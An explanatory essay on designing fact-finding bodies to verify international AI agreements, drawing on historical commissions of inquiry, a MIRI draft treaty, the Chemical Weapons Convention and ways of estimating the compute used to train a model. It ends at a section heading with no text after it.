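# Fact-finding bodies with narrow mandates for verifying AI agreements

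## What a fact-finding body with a narrow mandate is

A fact-finding body is a commission, panel, expert or tribunal that the parties to a dispute appoint to establish facts they disagree on. Its mandate, the text that appoints it, sets the question it may answer, its powers and its deadline. A body with a narrow mandate answers one question that evidence can settle and leaves blame and remedy to others. States have set up such bodies since the early twentieth century, and several recent proposals would use them in agreements that limit artificial intelligence (AI).

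Those proposals address disputes like the following one. States A and B have agreed that no one on their territory will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs). The total used to train a model, under a stated counting rule, is the model's training compute, and the agreed figure is a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies. State A now announces that a company in B has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. B replies that the run took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that the matter is closed. A bases its claim on its national technical means, that is, its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, and will not show B the intelligence. B has the logs of the training run, but A would not believe them.

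### Four decisions in one dispute

Verifying an AI agreement requires someone to establish what happened. An engineer with access to the data centre can work out how many chips ran, for how many days and at what utilisation (the share of a chip's maximum speed that a computation achieves), then multiply these to estimate the total computation. The result is a finding of fact, which states what happened or what someone measured without judging whether anyone broke a rule. It will have a margin of error, but two competent engineers with the same records should get fairly similar results.

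Whether those facts violate the agreement is a separate decision, called the determination of breach. With a numerical limit, this sometimes requires only comparing two numbers, but it can also require interpreting the agreement. Suppose the engineer finds that the company used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the initial training, as B claimed, and another 4 × 10²⁵ on later rounds of training the same model. The initial figure is under the limit, but the total, 1.2 × 10²⁶, is over it. A and B may now agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether "training" in their agreement includes the later rounds. More access to the data centre won't settle that. The question goes to lawyers or back to the two governments, unless the drafters already settled it by writing a counting rule.

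Responsibility raises further questions. B's government may have ordered the run, the company may have hidden it from the government, or the company may have rented its chips in a country that had not signed the agreement. Which of these happened matters less if B promised that no such run would take place, because the run itself then puts B in the wrong. But if B promised only to take reasonable care, someone has to find out what its officials knew and did.

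Finally, A and B have to settle what to do next. A might want the model deleted, or compensation, or a cut in B's supply of chips, or release from its own limit so that it can catch up. These choices depend on what each government will accept, and an engineer has no special standing to make them.

The case for separating measurement from judgment is mostly practical. Governments consent more easily to outside measurement, which risks an embarrassing number, than to outside judgment, which risks an order. The people who can reconstruct a training run are also rarely the people who should choose sanctions. But the separation is weakest where the rule is clearest. If the agreement contains a bare number and a good counting rule, a finding of 3 × 10²⁶ effectively decides whether there was a breach. Both governments know this beforehand, so B may fight over the choice of engineers as hard as it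 would have fought over the choice of a judge. A capability threshold, which applies a rule at a stated level of performance on stated tasks, raises a different problem, because the engineers must run tests and choosing the tests is partly a judgment.

### From the Hague to Bern

The idea entered general treaty law at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The delegates adopted a convention on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which included a few articles on international commissions of inquiry for disputes that arose from a difference of opinion on points of fact. The convention only recommended the procedure, excluded disputes that touched a state's honour or vital interests, and committed the parties to supply evidence only "as fully as they may think possible". A commission's report was limited to facts. It did not have the force of an arbitral award, and the parties were free to decide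 what effect to give it.

A test came five years later, on the night of 21 October 1904. The Russian Baltic Fleet, on its way to the war with Japan, fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, killing two fishermen and sinking a boat. The Russian admiral, Zinovy Rozhestvensky, maintained that Japanese torpedo boats had been among the trawlers, which Britain denied. The two governments referred the incident to five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, who sat in Paris and reported in February 1905. They found that there had been no torpedo boats, and a majority found the firing unjustified. Russia paid about £65,000 and the crisis ended.

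Dogger Bank deserves its reputation as the founding success of international fact-finding, but it is a poor example of a narrow mandate. Britain and Russia asked the admirals not only to establish the facts but also to say who was responsible and how much blame individuals bore. The commission therefore went well beyond the statement of facts that the 1899 convention described, and it softened the result by adding that its findings cast no discredit on Rozhestvensky's military qualities or his humanity. The dispute also involved honour and vital interests, since there was talk of war in Britain. Russia was already at war and had reason to avoid another, so the case supports the more modest claim that two governments that would rather not fight can use an inquiry to settle their dispute.

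The second Hague conference, in 1907, kept inquiries limited to facts and wrote fuller rules of procedure. Under those rules, the parties to each inquiry must draw up an agreement that defines which facts the commissioners will examine and how far their powers extend, which is a mandate in the sense used here.

The nearest modern descendant is the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission in Bern. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions provided for it in 1977, and it came into being in 1991. It has fifteen members, and 76 states have accepted it. Its task is to investigate alleged serious violations of the laws of war and establish what happened, without passing judgment. Its first investigation came 26 years later, in 2017, when the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) asked it to look into an explosion in eastern Ukraine that had killed a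 medic on an OSCE patrol. The investigators concluded that an anti-tank mine had caused the death. They also concluded that any recent laying of such mines on that road violated humanitarian law, because civilians commonly used it. This was a legal conclusion, although it did not name whoever had laid the mine. Even a body created only to establish facts found it hard to avoid legal conclusions, so a commission on AI can expect the same difficulty.

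Many United Nations commissions of inquiry are fact-finding bodies with broader mandates. Besides establishing facts, their mandates may include determining who is responsible for violations of international law and recommending how to hold them to account.

### Choices in designing such a body

Anyone drafting a mandate has to decide whether to set up the body before a dispute arises or after. A standing body can recruit staff, agree on methods and test its instruments in advance. But it may sit idle for a quarter of a century, as the one in Bern did, and methods for measuring AI would become outdated much faster than methods for identifying a mine. An ad hoc body costs nothing until someone needs it, but the parties must then agree on its members and its question when they trust each other least. Britain and Russia took about five weeks to agree on terms in 1904. A similar delay could be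 too long for an AI dispute, because a company could destroy the logs of a training run in an afternoon.

A fact-finding body's findings can be binding or advisory. A binding finding obliges the parties to accept the stated fact in whatever follows, but it does not by itself establish that anyone broke the agreement. In the dispute between A and B, a binding finding of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would stop B from contesting the figure, but B could still argue that the later rounds of training do not count. If the finding were advisory, as in the Hague model, B could contest both the figure and whether those rounds count, and the finding's force would depend on how many other governments believed it.

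If both parties must consent before a question is referred, the accused has a veto. Médecins Sans Frontières called for the Bern commission to investigate after American forces bombed its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people. Neither the United States nor Afghanistan had accepted the commission, and it did not investigate. The alternative is to let one party refer a question alone. The strongest version of this rule is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. This removes the veto, but party A might be tempted to accuse party B just to see inside B's data centres. To discourage this, a drafter can require a minimum of evidence, cap the number of requests in a year, or make A pay when it turns out to be wrong. Each of these measures will also deter some honest accusations.

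Usually each side names a member and outsiders hold the deciding votes. A formal inquiry in Bern has five commissioners who are nationals of neither side, and each side names one more. Such formulas are better at securing impartiality than competence. In 2002, after a bombing in Afghanistan, the United Nations published a humanitarian mission's observations as though they were the findings of an inquiry. A spokesman later conceded that this "might have been a mistake", since the staff had gone to assess relief needs and had pronounced on matters outside their training. With AI, it is hard to secure both impartiality and competence, because many of the people who know how to audit a very large training run work, or used to work, for the companies under suspicion.

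A narrow mandate helps most with access. Satellites can show A a building, its cooling plant and something of its power supply, but not what the chips inside computed. To determine that, the engineers need logs, perhaps code, perhaps the model itself, all of which B will regard as commercial or military secrets. A body with a single question can ask for less, and B can check that the engineers take away nothing else. The mandate should also cover what happens if B keeps the engineers out. It might allow them to report only that they could not determine the figure, which rewards B for refusing, or it might allow them to draw an inference against B, which makes their conclusion less strictly factual. A's secret intelligence poses a similar problem, since B will object to a conclusion that rests on evidence it never saw.

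The last choice is who reads the report. The Bern commission does not publish its findings unless all the parties to the conflict ask it to. This confidentiality makes governments more willing to grant access, but other states don't learn what the commission found. A drafter could compromise by having the body publish only whether the result was above or below the limit and keep the measurements confidential. The report might also go to an organ with power to act, as in one draft AI treaty, where a technical body reports and a council decides.

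### AI agreements in December 2026

The dispute between A and B would matter most for a limit on AI between the two leading powers, where it is still hypothetical. Press accounts of the US–China summits of September and November 2026 mention no ceiling on training compute or capability. Some binding law on AI exists, but the duties in the convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024 concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act applies to companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

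During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to report to the other. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), kept to "artificial intelligence". This difference is harmless in press releases but would be less so in a mandate, which needs a single text.

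Several specialists have suggested what the missing trigger might be. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that a likely one was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government would first have to require its own companies to report such events, then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. Her distinction is sensible, but the two governments are likely to dispute which kind of incident has occurred. If an American agent disables a Chinese hospital, Washington will use the channel to call it an accident, and nothing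 published about the channel provides for anyone to check that claim.

The November round was supposed to fill some of these gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Chinese state television's commentary account 玉渊谭天, listed what the round had to settle: a shared definition of "major risk", which events the two sides must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a softer agenda, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not show who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain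 Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the formal dialogue. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had chaired the first round in September. In early December it was still unclear whether the November round had taken place and what it had produced, so it would be rash to assume either that the two sides now have a trigger or that they tried and failed.

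The Shenzhen talks produced something close to a rule, but a fact-finding body could do very little with it. Bessent announced on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An investigator would need to know which operations are "major" and what counts as involvement, and would then need the command records of one of the two armed forces.

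The other 2026 arrangement is domestic and relies on auditors. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that is not legally binding. It has four layers, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Each company is to run internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, keep an internal team that checks those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the reports. CNA (2026) reported that officials and the companies set dates for these steps on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by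 the same January date.

The auditor under this accord is a weak fact-finder for anyone outside the company, judged by the design choices above. The accord does not specify who qualifies as independent or what the auditor must test, gives the government no role in choosing the auditor, and does not require publication. The commentary on Mondaq concedes that an auditor whom the company picks and pays can still do a meaningful review, and that boards may learn things from it they would not otherwise hear. But the auditor checks whether a company's own controls work as the company intended, not whether a model crossed a line that two parties had agreed on. A foreign government that doubted an American company's figures could not refer a question to the auditor and would have no right to read the auditor's findings.

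## A draft AI treaty in which a technical body reports and a council decides

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would give governments somewhere to raise doubts about another country's figures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft would ban building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states would join.

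The authors concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they call many of their numbers guesses. The draft is still worth working through because it is written out article by article with a commentary, so a reader can take a dispute and see who would decide what.

Its limits are far lower than the 10²⁶ FLOP in the dispute between A and B.

| Limit | What applies above it |
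|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | The party must report the training run beforehand and obtain approval |
| 10²³ FLOP | The agreement prohibits further training of an existing model |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The agreement prohibits the training run |
| 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must sit in a declared facility under monitoring |

An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The prohibition at 10²⁴ would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about three times as much computation to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the threshold. Scher and colleagues set it low to allow for better training methods. They would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their definition of a training run includes later rounds such as fine-tuning, which would have helped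 A and B, but it leaves open whether several runs on one model are counted together.

The chip limit reinforces the training limits. The authors calculate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit is also unusually easy for inspectors to check. The parties get 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities. After that, forty H100s in an unlisted warehouse are a violation regardless of what they computed, so an inspector only has to count them.

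### A technical staff under two governments

The draft's technical arm, the Coalition Technical Body, would have powers well beyond fact-finding. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the party concerned must give it the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. Its staff can refuse the run if they do not get enough access to the data. They can monitor the training, ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if they see "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". They keep a list of permitted training methods and can grant exemptions, for instance for self-driving cars or medical technology. Under Article XIII they can also test the models that come out of permitted runs to check whether the limits still make sense. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's Director-General can change a limit immediately, and the change can stand for thirty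 days before it needs approval from above.

The people who measure one model can therefore change the threshold for the next. Somebody has to be able to do that in a field that changes this quickly, and specialists are the obvious choice. But the body loses some of the protection of a narrow mandate, because a party that dislikes a measurement can complain that the staff who made it also write the rules.

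An Executive Council oversees the technical body. Its first two members are the United States and China, which fund the budget. The council sets that budget, appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, can recall the Director-General, and approves challenge inspections. It acts by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body. The council may admit other states as members or invite some to join its discussions without a vote. Parties that have not been admitted can lodge complaints but cannot make decisions.

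Inspectors from both founding countries, the United States and China, must also be present at the facility for every training run above 10²² FLOP anywhere in the coalition, and must approve the run in writing. A laboratory in France would therefore need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train even a fairly small model.

### One accusation, from notice to verdict

Suppose Washington suspects that an unlisted data centre in China has trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a complaint Beijing could equally bring about a site in Nevada. Under Article XI, Washington notifies Beijing, the Director-General and the council. Beijing must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain the activity within five days. Scher and colleagues borrowed this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which gives the accused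 state ten days. They halved the period because digital activity moves faster than chemical activity, and they suspect that even five days may be too long.

If the explanation does not satisfy Washington, it can ask the council to step in. The council shares what it knows, and it may have the technical body compile more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. Washington can also request a challenge inspection, at this stage or directly under Article X. If the council agrees, China must open the site within 24 hours. During those hours, officials from another party may watch the site and inspect the people and vehicles that leave it. Both the accuser and the accused must accept the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of suitable people to choose from. No party has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year on its territory unless the council changes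 the number.

The inspectors give the council only information relevant to the agreement. The council then decides whether there was a violation. If there was, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the forcible measures in Article XII.

The draft formally separates the finding of fact from the determination of breach, but one sentence in Article II ties the second closely to the first. If a party exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the agreement assumes that it was trying to build superintelligence. Once the inspectors report 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, China could not argue that the model was meant for translating documents. The council therefore avoids a dispute about motives, which inspectors could not settle anyway, but its decision depends heavily on one measurement.

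The procedure sets deadlines only for the accused. The council has no time limit for approving an inspection or deciding on a violation, and the inspectors have none for their report. If an accusation starts with a request for clarification, inspectors could enter the site after six days plus however long the council deliberates. The site's operators would have warning from the first day. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and nobody may stop a van carrying them out of the gate until the council has called the inspection. A direct request under Article X shortens the warning, but an accused founding member still learns of the request immediately because it has a vote.

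### Two votes to inspect, none to attack

That vote is the weakest point in the design. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the council, so China and the United States, where the authors locate most of the world's frontier AI development, can each block any inspection on their own territory. Either could also shield an ally. The consensus rule covers all "proactive" decisions of the council, a word that the draft does not define. If a ruling that someone broke the agreement counts as proactive, which seems likely, an accused founder could block the ruling against it. Smaller parties have no such veto, although they can object to particular inspectors.

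Scher and colleagues answer that neither the United States nor China would rely on these inspections alone. Article X commits both countries to check compliance independently, with their national technical means. All parties promise not to interfere with those means or hide things from them. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues believe both governments would insist on their own analysis whatever an international body reported, so they centralised only the few functions that had to be central and left the two countries as much autonomy as possible.

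This is probably a fair reading of what the two governments would accept. But it changes the technical body's purpose, because the findings would mostly go to two intelligence services, which would reach their own, possibly different, conclusions. The other parties would have to trust one service or the other.

National intelligence can also miss smaller data centres. The paper says that intelligence services can probably locate one with around 10,000 H100s. It calls detection uncertain at 1,000 chips and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. When a small site is known only from a rumour or a whistleblower's tip, a visit may be the only way to check, so the veto does the most harm there. The paper calls challenge inspections "a critical function" because parties who see no credible threat of detection may fear that their rivals are cheating. An inspection that the suspect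 can refuse does little to calm that fear.

Article XII has no comparable check. A party may take what the draft calls protective actions if there is "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop.

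But only the attacker has to assess the evidence beforehand, and the technical body need not have found anything. The council reviews the action afterwards, and the attacker takes part in the review if it is a founding member. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions. The United States could bomb a Chinese data centre on its own judgment, but would need China's vote to send inspectors into the same building. Fact-finding does play a part in ending an action, which must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased.

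Scher and colleagues defend this partly as realistic. They write that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and they believe that a threat deters better when everyone can read it. They also cite the need for speed. They set deadlines in hours and days, hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before acting, but they expect that some dangers might be too urgent to wait.

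The authors' own figures can be used to test the argument from speed. If sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, then 10,000 of them, on the same assumptions, need about 28 hours. A site of that size could cross the prohibited line before Beijing's acknowledgement was due, and no procedure would be fast enough to stop it. The harm from such a run would probably be small, because the authors put the line below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take the same site nearly four months, which would leave time for a week-long inspection.

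So the case for striking without a finding is weaker than it first appears, at least with the training methods of 2025. It would be stronger if the secret site were ten times bigger, which would cut the four months to twelve days, or if better methods made small runs dangerous. The second possibility is serious because, by an estimate the authors cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Their draft also restricts the research behind that trend, but they do not assume the restrictions would work perfectly.

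A drafter could keep the deterrent and still give the facts a larger role. Except in emergencies, the treaty could allow protective action only after the technical body has made a finding or a government has refused to admit its inspectors. Blocking an inspection would then expose a government to protective action, while a government that let the inspectors in could cite their report. A guilty party could stall the inspectors while it finished its training run, so the rule would need its own short deadline.

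### Stopping an inspection instead of approving it

Scher and colleagues took their challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, any member state can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, solely to determine facts. The request goes to the council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, and to its Director-General at the same time. The Director-General starts preparing once the paperwork is in order. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the point of entry.

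The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members vote against the inspection because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accusing and accused states may not vote. The council has 41 members, so if both states belong to it, 31 of the other 39 would have to object. The inspection goes ahead if the council cannot agree or does nothing, whereas a deadlock under the MIRI draft would prevent it.

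On a council of two, the convention's rule would in effect let each founder inspect the other on demand. If the United States accused China, neither could vote, so nobody could object and the inspection would proceed. A larger council would soften this effect. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, provided for a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection, so no single state could prevent one.

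Other changes between the two versions follow the same pattern. In the earlier text, an international agency kept information about declared training runs confidential unless it found that a run violated the treaty. It then had to give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. A proposed run could go ahead if the agency did not respond or ask for more time within thirty days. The later draft gives the information to the United States and China from the start and requires written approval from their inspectors. Scher and colleagues justify the smaller council by citing the two countries' lead in AI and the need to change the rules quickly. These are good reasons to let only a few states amend the agreement, but they don't explain why a state suspected of a violation should vote on its own inspection.

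The Chemical Weapons Convention also deals better with a host that obstructs. The inspected state may protect sensitive installations unrelated to the convention and propose alternatives to full access. In return, the final report must describe how much access and cooperation the inspectors received, along with their factual findings. Under such a rule, the engineers whom B keeps out of its data centre could report the obstruction as a fact and leave the council to decide whether it implies guilt. The council considers whether anyone broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the council considers whether it should pay some of the cost. The MIRI draft could adopt both provisions without changing the balance between its founders.

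However, the convention's strong rule is largely untested, because as far as is publicly known, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. Even when the vote is easy to win, accusing another state carries other risks. The accuser must set out the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect gains official support for its claim of innocence. A powerful suspect, or one with powerful allies, can also retaliate in matters unrelated to chemical weapons.

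### Inspections that start without an accuser

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a short analysis from Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari treat this reluctance as the main problem to design around. They observe that states have historically not used formal challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron, and conclude that verification of an AI treaty cannot depend on one state being willing to accuse another.

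Their evidence is a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with many members, an international institution supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time, roughly ten times the share in bilateral treaties. Their explanation is that mutual visits are manageable for two states but not for a hundred, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The MIRI draft is meant for many members, but its inspections resemble those of a bilateral treaty because American and Chinese inspectors check each other and everyone else.

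In the Uppsala data, institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. All ten clauses that protect national technical means from interference came from bilateral treaties. That may partly reflect how the database classifies clauses, because Scher and colleagues found similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is multilateral. The analysis grew out of a two-day research event. A count of clauses can show what negotiators were willing to sign, but it provides little evidence about which arrangements caught violators.

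On this basis Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with continuous monitoring as its first layer. It would collect data from electricity grids, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and any measurements companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities and follow up anomalies and requests from states. The novel part is that an anomaly in computing activity beyond a preset level would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any government having to name another.

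Under the MIRI draft, the council can consider an inspection because the technical body's own analysts have noticed something, so a formal accuser is not strictly necessary. The two founders must still agree to send inspectors. An automatic trigger would remove that vote too. The parties would have to negotiate how sensitive the trigger should be, but they would do so before they knew whose data centre it would flag, which should make them more reasonable.

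Setting the alarm threshold would still be hard, and the paper leaves that work for later. A sudden rise in a site's power use could mean a secret training run or a popular product gaining customers. A low threshold would send inspectors to lawful sites so often that governments would lose patience, while a high one would let a careful violator stay below it. The monitoring would also work best on big facilities that are already visible. A hundred chips in a warehouse barely register on a national grid, and the companies most willing to volunteer measurements are unlikely to be those hiding violations.

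Staffing is a further problem. According to the Uppsala analysis, international inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The organisation would need people who can tell a training run from ordinary use, and the companies it inspected could hire them away. It would also need to revise its inspection methods constantly, because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold.

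### Who would judge the breach

Even with an automatic trigger for inspections, someone must rule on the results. Both the MIRI draft and the Chemical Weapons Convention give that task to a council of governments. The convention at least bars the accuser and the accused from voting on whether to stop an inspection. The MIRI draft has no such rule, and its council would begin with only two members, the governments most likely to accuse each other.

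One alternative is a separate judicial body. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, mentions "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes" alongside a political council, a scientific commission, an agency that sets standards and monitors compliance, and a joint research laboratory. That list does not specify who the judges would be, which disputes they could hear or whether their rulings would be binding. Scher and colleagues had a more established model available. They based the council's role in disputes on a part of the Chemical Weapons Convention that also gives states the option of going to the International Court of Justice, but their own article on disputes names no court.

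A court could improve the MIRI draft by ruling on violations without the accused state's vote and by reviewing protective actions without the attacker taking part in the decision. Washington and Beijing would both dislike this and might well refuse to sign an agreement that included it. Even if they accepted a court, its judges would depend on the technical body for evidence about what happened inside a data centre. As long as either founder can veto an inspection, the judges in a case against that founder could have only the accuser's intelligence and the accused's denial to consider.

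## Deciding how much compute a training run used

Whoever judges a breach needs a figure for the training compute. Engineers can work out from the finished model how much arithmetic its training required, or estimate from the hardware how much arithmetic the chips performed. The two methods use different records, so a company that falsifies one set has to make the other agree with it.

### Two estimates and a narrow margin

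A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

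training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula ignores some smaller items, and for models that use only part of themselves on each token, engineers count only the parameters in use. The estimate from the hardware has four terms:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate this second figure for every customer from allocation logs, billing records and usage data. The companies would report it twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors.

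Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, and a company in B has trained a model on 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. An H100 peaks at 989 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips could have performed at most 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations. The run broke the limit if utilisation was above about 39%. At 30% utilisation the chips would have performed 7.7 × 10²³ operations, and at 45% they would have performed 1.15 × 10²⁴.

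Both figures are believable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the utilization of AI chips anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, and describes about 50% as common in training. A count of chips and days therefore can't show whether the company stayed under the limit. It could show this for a much shorter run, because even at peak speed these chips would need almost twelve days to reach the limit.

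Under the other formula, the company's declared 16 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens give a total of 7.7 × 10²³. If it actually used 12 trillion tokens, the total was 1.15 × 10²⁴. An inspector can count the parameters in the finished model but not the tokens used to train it, so the dispute is over whether the company used the additional 4 trillion tokens.

The training log, if genuine, should settle how many tokens the run processed, because it records the time and number of tokens for each step. Processing eight trillion tokens in 30 days requires 3.1 million tokens a second, and twelve trillion requires 4.6 million. The engineers can run the company's code on the same type of chip to see which speed it reaches. If it reaches 4.6 million, a company that reported eight trillion has to explain why its own run was so slow. Allocation logs would show whether some chips were doing other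 work, and copies of the model saved during training would show how far it had got on each date. The company's own utilisation figure is little help as a check, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the tokens processed, so a false token count would produce a matching false utilisation figure.

### What the mandate has to count

The same run can also have two correct totals. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later. Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOP, which count each operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. If the software repeats the model's entire first pass over each token, the hardware total is a third higher. The company's total then rises from 7.7 × 10²³, which is within the limit, to 1.02 × 10²⁴, just over it, although the model and the data are the same.

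Other choices matter as much. Each row below the first adds one item to the declared run.

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| The declared run, each operation once | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Also operations that the software repeated | 1.02 × 10²⁴ |
| Also an abandoned 12-day attempt on the same chips | 1.08 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the work of a 100-billion-parameter model that wrote all the training text | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

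A drafter has to start with the number format, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peak speeds for Nvidia's older A100 chip from 19.5 trillion operations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic to 624 trillion in 8-bit integers. A mandate that names only "H100 chips at peak speed" therefore doesn't settle the second term of the hardware formula. A limit in FLOP, read literally, would also leave out integer operations, because they are not floating-point operations. The American executive order of 2023 avoided this problem by setting its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations".

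Compute used in training after the initial run is hard to count. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task and then learns from the better ones. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, and the developer may discard most attempts. The mandate should specify whether discarded attempts count. The MIRI draft and the EU each define what counts, but neither definition would bind a body under another agreement.

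If a rule excludes failed runs, a company can call a run a failure and later use what it produced, though counting them seems harsh because a crash adds nothing to the model. Synthetic data creates a similar loophole. A developer can train a small model on text that a much larger model wrote, and a rule that counts only the small model's training would miss most of the computation used to produce that model. If the rule also counts the computation used to generate the text, the drafter must still decide whether to include the larger model's original training, which may have taken place years earlier in another country.

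A company might also train three models with 4 × 10²³ FLOP each and merge them into one. Each run is lawful, but together they used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The simplest remedy is to count compute per finished model, including every run that shaped its parameters. The same rule works for one run spread over several sites if the body is allowed to collect records at all of them. If one site is in a country outside the agreement, the body may have to report a minimum instead of a total.

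Alternatively, a drafter could count all the work the declared chips did and let the company justify each exclusion. This method is cruder and would sometimes count harmless work, but it is easier to audit because chips and hours add up to a known total, whereas an auditor has to reconstruct a model's history from records its maker controls.

### From declarations to measurements

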